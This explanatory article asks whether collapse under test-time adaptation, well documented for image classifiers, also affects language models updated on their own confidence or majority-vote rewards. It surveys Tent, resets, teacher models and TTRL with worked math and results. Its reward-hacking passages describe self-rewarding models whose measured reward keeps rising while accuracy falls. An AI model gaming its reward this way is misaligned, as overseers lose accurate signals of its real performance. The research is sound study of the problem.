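# Do the collapse results of test-time adaptation apply to language models that keep learning?

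## What are test-time adaptation and continual learning in language models?

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly on a long stream of data while trying to preserve what it has already learned. Much of the evidence on test-time adaptation comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Many of these classifiers improve at first as they adapt but later perform worse than if they had never adapted, which researchers call collapse.

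Language models have mostly kept the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) between releases, so the collapse results for classifiers had little bearing on them. Research groups now update language models during use in several ways. It is not obvious whether these models will collapse too, because they start from much broader training than the classifiers did, write open-ended text, and sometimes work on problems where a program can check the answer.

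### A classifier that trains on its own guesses

An image classifier gives each picture a probability for every class, and the probabilities sum to one. Suppose developers train one on sharp daylight photographs to recognize cats, dogs and foxes, and someone then installs it in a camera in a foggy wood. The new pictures differ systematically from the training pictures, which researchers call distribution shift, and accuracy drops. For one blurred animal the classifier outputs cat 0.5, dog 0.3, fox 0.2, and nobody is there to supply the right answer.

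Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, where p is the probability of each class. With natural logarithms, the prediction for the blurred animal has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. *Tent* (2020) introduced a method that adjusts the network during use to lower entropy. If adaptation moves the probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, entropy falls to 0.39 and the classifier is much more confident. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) call this method a foundation for the leading techniques that followed.

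The entropy calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels. The result is also 0.39 whichever animal has the 0.9. If the animal was a fox, adaptation has cut the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.03, even though the drop in entropy looks like progress.

Pseudo-labels carry the same risk. The method trains on the picture as if a person had labeled it with the classifier's most probable class, "cat". Both signals help when the classifier's top guess is usually right. But each update changes the weights that produce the next guess, so if the guesses are usually wrong, mistakes can build on one another. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes this as error accumulation.

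A language model is a kind of classifier that, at each step, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one token and repeats the process. Entropy and pseudo-labels therefore apply to language models almost unchanged. Text also offers another signal that needs no labels, because the model can predict the next token and compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual score is the average negative log probability of the true token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the score rises by 1 nat per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true tokens falls by a factor of about 2.7. As long as a person wrote the text, this signal contains information from outside the model, unlike entropy.

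In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks, each with its own correctly labeled examples and its own kind of data. The aim is a low total loss over all the tasks, including those whose data the model no longer sees. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) restate this standard definition for language models in *Beyond Static Models*. Test-time adaptation, by contrast, uses no labels and often aims only to do well on the current inputs. The two overlap when a model adapts without labels for a long time and users still expect it to keep its old abilities.

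### Five ways a language model can change in use

Models that keep learning can differ in three ways that matter for collapse: where their inputs come from, where the learning signal comes from, and how long the changes to the model last.

| Kind of change | Source of the inputs | Learning signal | Does it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt update | The user's prompt | Prediction of the prompt's own tokens | No, the weights go back before the next prompt |
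| Test-time training on a stream | Text the model reads or writes | Prediction of the next token in that text | Yes, along the stream |
| Reinforcement learning from intrinsic rewards | Problems without answers | The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from user behavior | Users' requests | Whether users accept, reject or correct the output | Yes, for everyone who gets the updated model |
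| Written memory | Conversations and documents | None that reaches the weights | The notes persist, the weights stay fixed |

Per-prompt updating is the most cautious way of changing weights. In the version that Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, study, the model takes a few training steps on the prompt, writes its answer, and discards the changes. Learning to predict a question does not obviously help with answering it, and their approximation shows when it does:

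log P_new(answer | prompt) ≈ log P_old(answer | prompt) + η ⟨g_prompt, g_answer⟩

Here η is the step size, and the two g terms are gradients, the directions to move the weights to make the prompt or the answer more probable. The bracket is their inner product. The update helps if the two directions roughly agree and hurts if they conflict. Nobody can check this when the model is in use, because computing the second gradient requires the right answer. Xu and colleagues found that a single fixed step size was unreliable, since small steps had almost no effect and large ones could do damage. Such damage cannot accumulate, because it ends with the prompt.

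Test-time training on a stream loses that protection. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) mainly study models that take one training step after every 1,024 tokens. These steps are meant to serve as memory by keeping information in the weights after the text has left the model's attention window, the recent text it can consult directly. Luo et al. call processing text without changing the weights "reading" and keeping the update "writing".

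It matters a lot whether a model learns from someone else's text or its own, even though the update rule is the same. When the model learns from a novel, the learning signal comes from the novelist's text. Luo and colleagues found that keeping the updates lowered prediction loss slightly on eleven streams of real text, by 0.034 nats on average. When the model learns from its own output, it forms a closed loop in which the current weights generate a chunk, the update on that chunk changes the weights, and the changed weights generate the next chunk.

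Reinforcement learning samples a model's outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. An intrinsic reward is a score computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards are higher when the model is more confident, for instance when the entropy at each token is lower. The paper traces these rewards directly to test-time adaptation in classifiers. Ensemble-based rewards are higher when the model's outputs agree more with each other.

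The most common agreement reward is a majority vote. Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times and gives 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five samples with the answer 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the majority answer serves as a pseudo-label. An external check instead tests the answer against something outside the model, such as the result of running a program, so the reward does not depend on how many samples agree.

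User behavior is also an outside signal, though an imprecise one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the running example of a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users push back when the assistant refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction could gradually come to refuse less, even if no one attacks it. Cursor, which makes coding tools, has trained models on user behavior. This signal can correct errors that a majority vote would confirm, but users can also accept suggestions that are incorrect.

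When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is usually drawing on written memory. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. The model's weights do not change. A false note can cause mistakes in later conversations, and enough false notes could make the whole system worse, but deleting them restores it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no comparably reliable way to remove one bad lesson from the weights.

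### What leading public models do at the end of 2026

Leading public models still appear to run with fixed weights between releases, supplemented by written memory. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the usual cycle, in which companies train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. They may collect user feedback, but they use it to train a new version, which they evaluate before release.

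Two papers from later in 2026 also treat it as normal for a model's weights to stay frozen after training. In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, from September, Hernández-Lobato (2026) writes that, as a result, whatever a user supplies has to go into the prompt again with each request. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), from November, presents a 27-billion-parameter model editing its own weights as a departure from developers' practice of training a model once and then freezing it.

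Both are researchers' general descriptions, not statements by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google about the models they serve. Outsiders also have little information on how often companies replace a model behind the same name. So "fixed" here means only that a model probably does not learn from a conversation while it is happening. Next month's model may have different weights.

### Collapse, forgetting and reward hacking

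Press and colleagues count a classifier as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same pretrained model without adaptation. If a frozen model scores 40%, and an adapting copy climbs to 55% and then slips to 45%, the copy has lost most of its gain and its trend is worrying, but it has not collapsed. It would count as collapsed at 35%, provided that its own updates caused the fall rather than a harder test.

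Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns something new. Chen and colleagues define the severe form, catastrophic forgetting, as a sharp decline on previous tasks during training on new ones. Forgetting can happen without mistaken labels. For example, a model that trains on error-free legal documents can get worse at medicine because the updates overwrite weights it used for medicine. Whether that also counts as collapse depends on the test, because the model would improve on a law exam but do worse than its frozen copy on a medical exam.

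Reward hacking means that the measured reward rises without the model getting better at the intended task. Under a majority-vote reward, the easy way for this to happen is for the model's answers to the same problem to agree more often. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem, so its reward reaches the maximum while its accuracy falls. Reward hacking can begin well before collapse. In the 40% example, it could already have been under way as accuracy fell from 55% to 45%.

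The three often occur together but need different remedies. Retraining the model with correct answers in place of the self-made signal can help tell them apart. If the decline disappears, the signal caused it, but if old skills still fade, the model is forgetting. He et al. ran the first half of this test with a small Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems. Training on majority votes did about as well as training on true answers at first, but then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Mixing old examples into the training data, a common remedy for forgetting, would not have corrected wrong votes.

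### Four measures that share a name

Researchers who report collapse in language models rarely measure it as Press et al. did. For example, He et al. track reward accuracy, which is how often the reward the model gives itself matches the reward the true answer would have earned. They record the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% and call it the Model Collapse Step.

That condition is much more extreme than falling below the frozen model. If the correct answer in the earlier example is 20, all eight answers are wrong, but the three minority answers still received the 0 they deserved, so three of the eight rewards are correct. Reward accuracy drops to zero only if all eight samples say 12. It therefore approaches zero when a model has become nearly unanimous and is wrong on nearly every problem. Such a model has almost certainly collapsed by the accuracy measure too, unless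 its frozen copy was already very inaccurate, but it may have fallen below the frozen model long before. He and colleagues use this threshold to rank base models by how well they will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. It suits that purpose, but it would detect collapse too late in a deployed model.

Luo and colleagues measure prediction of human-written text that the model did not generate. They run two copies from the same start, one that keeps its updates on generated text and one that discards them, and compute

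H = (last loss − first loss, updates kept) − (last loss − first loss, updates discarded)

A positive H means that keeping the updates made prediction worse. Subtracting the second copy's loss controls for the effect of merely reading a long stretch of generated text, which could also change the loss. Both copies keep what they learned from the human text that opens each stream, so the second copy is not completely frozen. H therefore isolates the effect of learning from generated text, but it doesn't show whether the whole procedure works better than making no updates at all.

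A model that scores worse on human text does not necessarily give worse answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a related point about pretraining, when a model learns from raw text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A model could get better at such tasks while getting worse at predicting novels. A model whose loss rises by several nats can barely predict ordinary text and is unlikely to be useful for much, but a rise of a tenth of a nat is little evidence either way about its mathematical ability.

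The word "collapse" is best known from "model collapse", in which developers train a new model on the output of an older one, then a third on the output of the second, and rare kinds of output may disappear. Ding calls this related to the collapse of a self-rewarding model but distinct from it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety, the loss of rare data, and the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain.

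Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round of training on synthetic pictures and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

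Accuracy can rise as variety falls, and the loss of variety is sometimes desirable. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a math problem in 60% of samples and spreads the rest over dozens of different mistakes. Training that raises the 60% to 99% removes nearly all of the rare outputs, which is an improvement because they were wrong. The same narrowing would harm a model that writes stories, because it would write the same story almost every time.

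## What do the image-classifier studies show about collapse?

Tent lowers the entropy of a classifier's predictions by changing only a small part of the network. Image classifiers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. For each channel (one of the many features a layer computes), the layer does two things:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

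Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. In *Tent*, adaptation touches nothing else, and γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's weights. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method takes 64 images at a time and does the following with each batch:

1. Each normalization layer computes μ and σ from the batch itself and ignores the values from training.
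2. The network predicts a class for every image.
3. The method averages the entropy of those predictions.
4. One gradient step moves γ and β in the direction that lowers the average. The new values take effect with the next batch.

Nothing returns γ and β to their old values, so they go on changing for as long as images arrive.

The idea is reasonable, because a classifier's low-entropy predictions on corrupted pictures are right more often than its high-entropy ones. Tent also did well in its first tests, including on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. At the highest severity, the frozen model got 59.2% right and Tent got 85.7%. Step 1 alone reached 82.7%, so most of the gain came from the batch statistics, which the network replaces with every batch. The entropy training, whose mistakes can accumulate,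 added three points.

In one early failure, a model that had learned handwritten digits adapted to photographs of house numbers, and its accuracy fell from 28.7% to 20.2%. Press and colleagues point out that the usual tests restarted the model from its original weights for every type and severity of corruption, so no model adapted for very long.

### Why the leading class gains

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the logit of class i is −p_i(log p_i + H). Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a step of size η changes the logit by

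Δz_i = η p_i (log p_i + H)

Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.673. If η is 1, the first class's logit changes by 0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.673) = +0.097 and the second's by 0.4 × (−0.916 + 0.673) = −0.097. The probabilities become 0.646 and 0.354, so the next step starts with a larger gap between them.

A class gains if its probability is above e^(−H) and loses if it is below. For the blurred animal in the foggy wood (cat 0.5, dog 0.3, fox 0.2), the threshold is 0.36, so only "cat" gains. The formula doesn't include the true class, so "cat" gains just as much if the animal is a fox.

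Entropy training pushes a model only weakly when its prediction is close to even or close to certain. With two classes, the push is zero at 50–50, peaks when the more likely class has a probability of about 0.82, and falls to a fifth of that peak at 0.99. A model that has become certain of everything gets almost no further signal, so entropy training won't get it out of that state.

Tent changes γ and β, which all pictures share, rather than the logits of each picture separately. *Tent* relies on this sharing as a safeguard. Training on a single picture could give all the probability to its top class, whereas shared weights have to suit the whole batch. But a useless solution remains, because the entropy also falls to zero when every picture is given the same class with full confidence.

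Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this collapse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they ran Tent on a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with noisy ImageNet pictures. Adaptation stayed stable at noise severity 3 out of 5, but at severity 5 the network came to predict one class for nearly every picture. The gradients grew suddenly as the collapse began and then shrank to almost nothing, as the formula implies for a model that is certain.

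### Batch statistics and the order of the stream

Step 1 of Tent relies on each batch being a fair sample of the pictures to come. Niu and colleagues describe three common situations in which it is not. If a batch mixes several kinds of corruption, one mean and one standard deviation fit none of them well. If the batch is small, the estimates are noisy. And if classes arrive unevenly, the statistics reflect whichever class dominates. For example, if a herd passes the camera and all 64 pictures show deer, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what the pictures have in common, which the network needs to recognize deer.

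Group normalization and layer normalization avoid this problem because they compute their statistics within each picture. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extension of the work, compared networks with different normalization layers. The table gives their accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, at the highest severity.

| Network and normalization | Frozen | Tent, pictures sorted by class | Tent, one picture per batch |
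|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Changing the ResNet-50's normalization prevented that total failure, but Tent still did worse than no adaptation. The vision transformer did much better on average, though it differs from the other two networks in more than its normalization. Despite its better average, it still collapsed in some tests. On pictures sorted by class, Tent cut its accuracy from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise and from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow. Language models also use layer normalization or close variants of it, so they avoid the batch-statistics problem but not necessarily the other one.

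A severe shift seems to bias the model before adaptation starts. Niu and colleagues measured how strongly the network's internal features favored particular classes. At severity 5 this bias started out larger than at severity 3, and its growth accelerated early in adaptation, before the collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, likewise finds that collapse is more likely when the predicted class proportions are far from the true ones before entropy training begins.

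*CAMA* (2026) proposes a mechanism for collapse in vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. Corruption makes the features of different pictures more alike, which biases the predictions toward certain classes, and entropy minimization amplifies this bias until the predictions collapse. This fits the gradient formula, since if corruption puts a class slightly ahead on many pictures, entropy minimization raises that class's probability on all of them.

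### What longer streams revealed

Continually Changing Corruptions, a 2023 benchmark by Press and colleagues, uses 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the previous standard test. It applies two corruptions to each ImageNet picture and gradually fades one out while strengthening the other, much as fog turns into rain. Press and colleagues chose the strengths so that a frozen ResNet-50 would score roughly the same throughout, at about 34% on the easy level, 17% on the medium level and 2% on the hard level. A long decline in an adapting model's accuracy therefore can't be due to the pictures getting harder.

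The study compared Tent with several methods that try to prevent collapse. ETA trains only on images whose predictions are fairly confident and differ from the average of earlier predictions. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values. RDumb, the method the study proposed, runs ETA and resets all weights to their original values every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over whole runs.

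| ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Fresh batch statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Periodic reset (RDumb) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent collapsed at every level. Its first step alone, without entropy training, beat the frozen model at every level, so the entropy training caused the collapse.

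ETA's results show how misleading a shorter test can be. On the older stream of 750,000 images, ETA scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of collapse. On the medium level of the new benchmark, it scored 1.1%. CoTTA, a method designed for continual adaptation, fell from 34.0% on the older test to 7.7% on the medium level, less than half the frozen model's accuracy. CoTTA's accuracy was already declining on the older test, but the stream was too short to show where it would settle.

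EATA was the exception, since it stayed above the frozen ResNet-50 at all three difficulty levels, though not with every network tested. But when Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran EATA on the same benchmark in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, they got similar results on the easy and medium levels but only 0.8% on the hard level, where the frozen model scored 1.3%. The teams used different code, which may explain the difference. If so, EATA's protection against collapse depends on implementation details, which makes it hard to rely on.

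Resetting works well because the useful part of adaptation is fast. On individual corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset removes all the accumulated damage, and the model then relearns quickly. The interval doesn't need to be exact. In the tuning experiments, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but it dropped to 42.1% with one every 125 steps, because the model had too little time to adapt.

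Press and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy in a model with only two input features. The two classes differ mainly along one direction, and corruption adds noise mostly along another. Tent can change only how much weight each feature gets. With moderate noise, the model came to rely on the direction that separates the classes and stayed stable. With stronger noise, it reached that direction but then shifted toward the noisy one, and accuracy got worse while entropy kept falling. Entropy fell because the points are so spread out along the noisy direction that a model relying on it places most of them far from its decision boundary, which makes it confident about nearly all of them.

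### How a few wrong labels become a collapse

Methods that train on pseudo-labels also decline. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) explains this with a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Points come in equal numbers from two classes with the same spread, one centered on 0 and the other on 2. The classifier keeps an estimate of each center and labels each point according to the nearer estimate. After each batch, it moves each estimate a little toward the average of the points that just received that label.

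If some points from the second class get the first label, they pull the first estimate toward 2, and the boundary moves with it. More points from the second class then fall on the wrong side and pull the estimate further. In the simulation, the classifier stayed accurate when the researchers left its labels alone. When they flipped 10% of the correct second-class labels at every step, the two clusters merged and every point got the same label.

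Let D be the true distance between the centers, d the distance from the first estimate to the second class's true center, ε the share of points with the first label that really belong to the second class, p₀ the share of first-class points in the stream, and α the update rate. Then

d_new − d_old ≤ α p₀ (D − d_old / (1 − ε))

At the start, d equals D, which is 2. If ε is 0.1, the bracket is 2 − 2/0.9 = −0.22, so the estimate has to move toward the wrong class. When d has fallen to 1.8, the bracket is zero and the inequality no longer forces the estimate to move. A constant error rate therefore does limited damage. For a full collapse, ε has to keep rising to 0.5, the second class's share of all points, as the estimate moves. The estimate is then at 1, halfway between the classes, and the classifier treats all the data as one cluster.

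The update rate α multiplies the whole bracket, so in this model a slower update postpones the drift without changing where it leads.

Real networks behave similarly. Hoang and colleagues tested several methods on twenty passes through the same corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a method called RoTTA started at 75.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the frozen model. It fell below the frozen model on the seventh pass and finished at 29.7%. By then, the network labeled almost every animal "deer" and labeled vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the original model were the most likely to merge, which suggests that collapse is partly predictable.

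Another method, TRIBE, took longer to collapse. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C started at 36.4% and was 20.2% on the tenth pass, still above the frozen model's 18.0%. It fell to 3.5% two passes later and finished at 0.1%. A test that ended after ten passes would have shown a worrying decline but no collapse.

Unlike Press and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues say a model has collapsed when its chance of predicting some class goes to zero although that class still occurs. This can happen while overall accuracy is above the frozen model's, for instance if the lost class is rare. Their definition would identify collapse earlier in such cases, but it would miss a model that still predicted every class, but inaccurately.

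Their own method, PeTTA, tracks how far the features of each class have moved from their original positions. As the distance grows, PeTTA pulls the weights back more strongly and makes smaller updates. It also trains the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's. PeTTA averaged 39.5% accuracy over twenty passes of ImageNet-C, against 27.2% for periodic resets. A weight penalty of fixed strength barely raised accuracy above the 6.6% reached without one. Press and colleagues had found a likely reason. In their experiment, the weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had already collapsed.

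I would not treat PeTTA as a solved case, however.

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested PeTTA on the Press benchmark. It scored 13.4%, below the frozen model's 16.8%, while periodic resets reached 37.0%. Hoang and colleagues had reported the opposite order on that benchmark, with about 36% for PeTTA and 25% for resets. Neither paper explains the difference. PeTTA also needs statistics about the features of the original training data, which whoever runs the model may not have.

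### Teachers and resets in 2026

Many methods try to steady the pseudo-labels with a second copy of the network. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and after each step the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's:

teacher_new = β × teacher_old + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the teacher changes slowly and a few bad updates hardly affect it. But the original model's share in the teacher after n steps is βⁿ, which falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes. With a β of 0.9999, the same decline takes ten times as long.

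The experiments by Sójka and colleagues match this arithmetic. With a simple loss that makes the student agree with the teacher, accuracy was 27.3% over one pass through ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, but it averaged 7.9% over twenty passes. They also tried the slower teacher in CoTTA, where it did better than a permanently frozen teacher over twenty passes but much worse over a hundred.

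Their proposed remedy, the frozen teacher, raised the twenty-pass result from 7.9% to 31.3% with the simple loss. A student can outperform such a teacher because the two networks receive differently altered versions of each picture, so the student learns more than how to copy. Freezing stops the student's mistakes from making the teacher worse, though the teacher still makes mistakes of its own.

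Freezing the teacher makes adaptation more stable but can lower accuracy. With batches of 64, it cut CoTTA's accuracy over twenty passes of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. It also doesn't prevent every collapse. RoTTA with a frozen teacher still fell to 4.1% on that test when the researchers multiplied its learning rate by ten.

Resetting a model on a fixed schedule can erase useful adaptation or come too late, so Lim and colleagues reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated in a few classes. Their method averages the logits over each batch, converts the averages into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger.

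Applying this to ETA raised accuracy on the hard level of the Press benchmark from 9.8% with periodic resets to 17.1%. The gains on the easy and medium levels were only about two points. The researchers chose their settings on a small part of the hard level, which may have helped somewhat on that level. In another experiment, lowering the threshold improved accuracy even though it causes more unnecessary resets. Occasionally discarding a good model seems to hurt accuracy less than letting a biased one keep training.

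Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no collapse when they ran Tent, EATA and fresh batch statistics through 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without resets. Tent even improved when a corruption returned, from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise. But the stream was short. If its batches held 200 images, as in their main experiment, it had about 51,000 images, under 1% of a run by Press and colleagues. RoTTA fell below its frozen model only after roughly a million CIFAR-10-C images.

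Collapse is common but not inevitable when classifiers adapt over long streams of images, and length alone does not explain it. Press and colleagues saw no collapse in Tent on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images. Sójka and colleagues, however, measured 20.1% accuracy for Tent on the same dataset over about 3 million images, against 56.5% for the frozen model. These results conflict, probably because the setups differed, for example in the network or the learning rate.

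Guha Majumdar and Saha also found a milder kind of harm. In 6 of 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Tent did worse than the frozen model even from a fresh start. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. The largest loss among their examples is 1.1 points, and fresh batch statistics alone caused 0.8 of it. These models technically met the Press definition of collapse, but nothing suggests that their errors were compounding.

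### Seven findings to test on language models

1. **Accuracy often rises early and declines later.** The training loss can keep improving throughout, so it gives no warning.
2. **Short tests miss the decline.** ETA looked safe over 750,000 images and failed over 7.5 million.
3. **Predictions concentrate on a few classes.** Similar classes tend to merge first, and the concentration is measurable without labels.
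4. **Hard shifts and weak starting models bring collapse sooner.** These experiments can't fully separate the two, because a shift counts as hard when the starting model does badly on it. Hard shifts also offer the largest early gains.
5. **Batch statistics and stream order matter.** Small batches and long runs of one class can ruin a network with batch normalization, and other kinds of normalization reduce the risk without removing it.
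6. **Moving-average teachers and weight penalties often only delay collapse.** A permanently frozen teacher is more reliable, but it can limit how much the model learns.
7. **Periodic reset is hard to beat.** Better-timed resets do beat it, mainly on the hardest streams, while the evidence for more elaborate safeguards such as PeTTA is inconsistent.

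## Do language models collapse when rewarded for confidence or agreement?

They can. When a language model is trained long enough with rewards for agreeing with itself, its accuracy usually rises and then falls, much as a classifier's does under entropy training. The evidence comes mostly from fairly small models on math problems, whose final answers are easy to compare.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed test-time reinforcement learning, the method behind most of these experiments. It replaces the classifier's single guess with a vote among dozens of sampled answers.

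### From sampled answers to an update

TTRL takes a set of problems without answers, typically a whole benchmark, and repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem. They differ because each token is a random draw.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
3. The method keeps 32 of the solutions for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't.
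4. An algorithm called GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. A gradient step makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. The changed model then produces the next votes.

Suppose 24 of the 32 solutions match the vote. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the others gets −1.73. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

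The early gains are large. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the test problems without their answers, and its accuracy also rose on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

The trained models also became more accurate than the majority votes they started from. In one run on AMC, another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on single samples ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority votes. The votes must therefore have improved during training. There were also a few small losses, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

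A model can learn from majority votes that are mostly wrong, because most of the rewards can still be right. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". As in the earlier example with eight samples, a wrong answer still gets the right reward if it differs from a wrong majority answer, and here the wrong answers were widely scattered.

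I find the 92% less reassuring than it sounds. When the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and any correct solution gets 0. Training also makes the answers agree, which removes the scatter and the lucky hits that depend on it.

### How the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what would happen if the model fully optimized each round of rewards before voting again. For a single problem, the model maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the current model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best new distribution over solutions y is

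p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Before the division by Z, each solution with the majority answer gets multiplied by e^(1/β), and every other solution keeps its old value. Let m be the total probability of the majority answer. Its odds then become

m_new / (1 − m_new) = e^(1/β) × m_old / (1 − m_old)

Suppose β is 1, the most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.4, and the correct answer has 0.3. The wrong answer's odds start at 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and each full update multiplies them by 2.72. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so the correct answer always has half of the remaining probability.

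| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Chance that 16 samples miss the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 57% |

After three updates, a group of 16 samples is more likely than not to contain no correct answer. If the correct answer had been the one that started at 0.4, the same updates would have raised its probability to 0.93.

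He and colleagues also state a theorem about ordinary training, in which each round takes only one step toward the full update. The majority answer's probability, m, converges to 1, and the remaining probability, 1 − m, shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability strictly increases at every step.

Strict increase is not enough. A leader that goes from 0.4 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on gains at every step but never gets past 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If every step covers exactly a fraction f, the factor approaches

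1 − f × (1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1, this factor is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for steps that go a tenth of the way. Even full updates approach 0.37 only gradually. In the table, the remaining probability is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41.

So with the stronger assumption, the theorem predicts where training on a single problem leads, but it doesn't reliably predict how long that takes. He et al.'s default runs don't even include the KL penalty, so β has no definite value in them.

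They also tested the prediction directly by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the samples. It stayed in the lead throughout, and after 50 steps it had between 98.5% and 99.8%.

When each vote uses fewer samples, the model's most likely answer loses more often. In the worked example, the correct answer would win by chance in about a quarter of votes with 16 samples each, and in about 15% of votes with 64. Each win raises the correct answer's probability.

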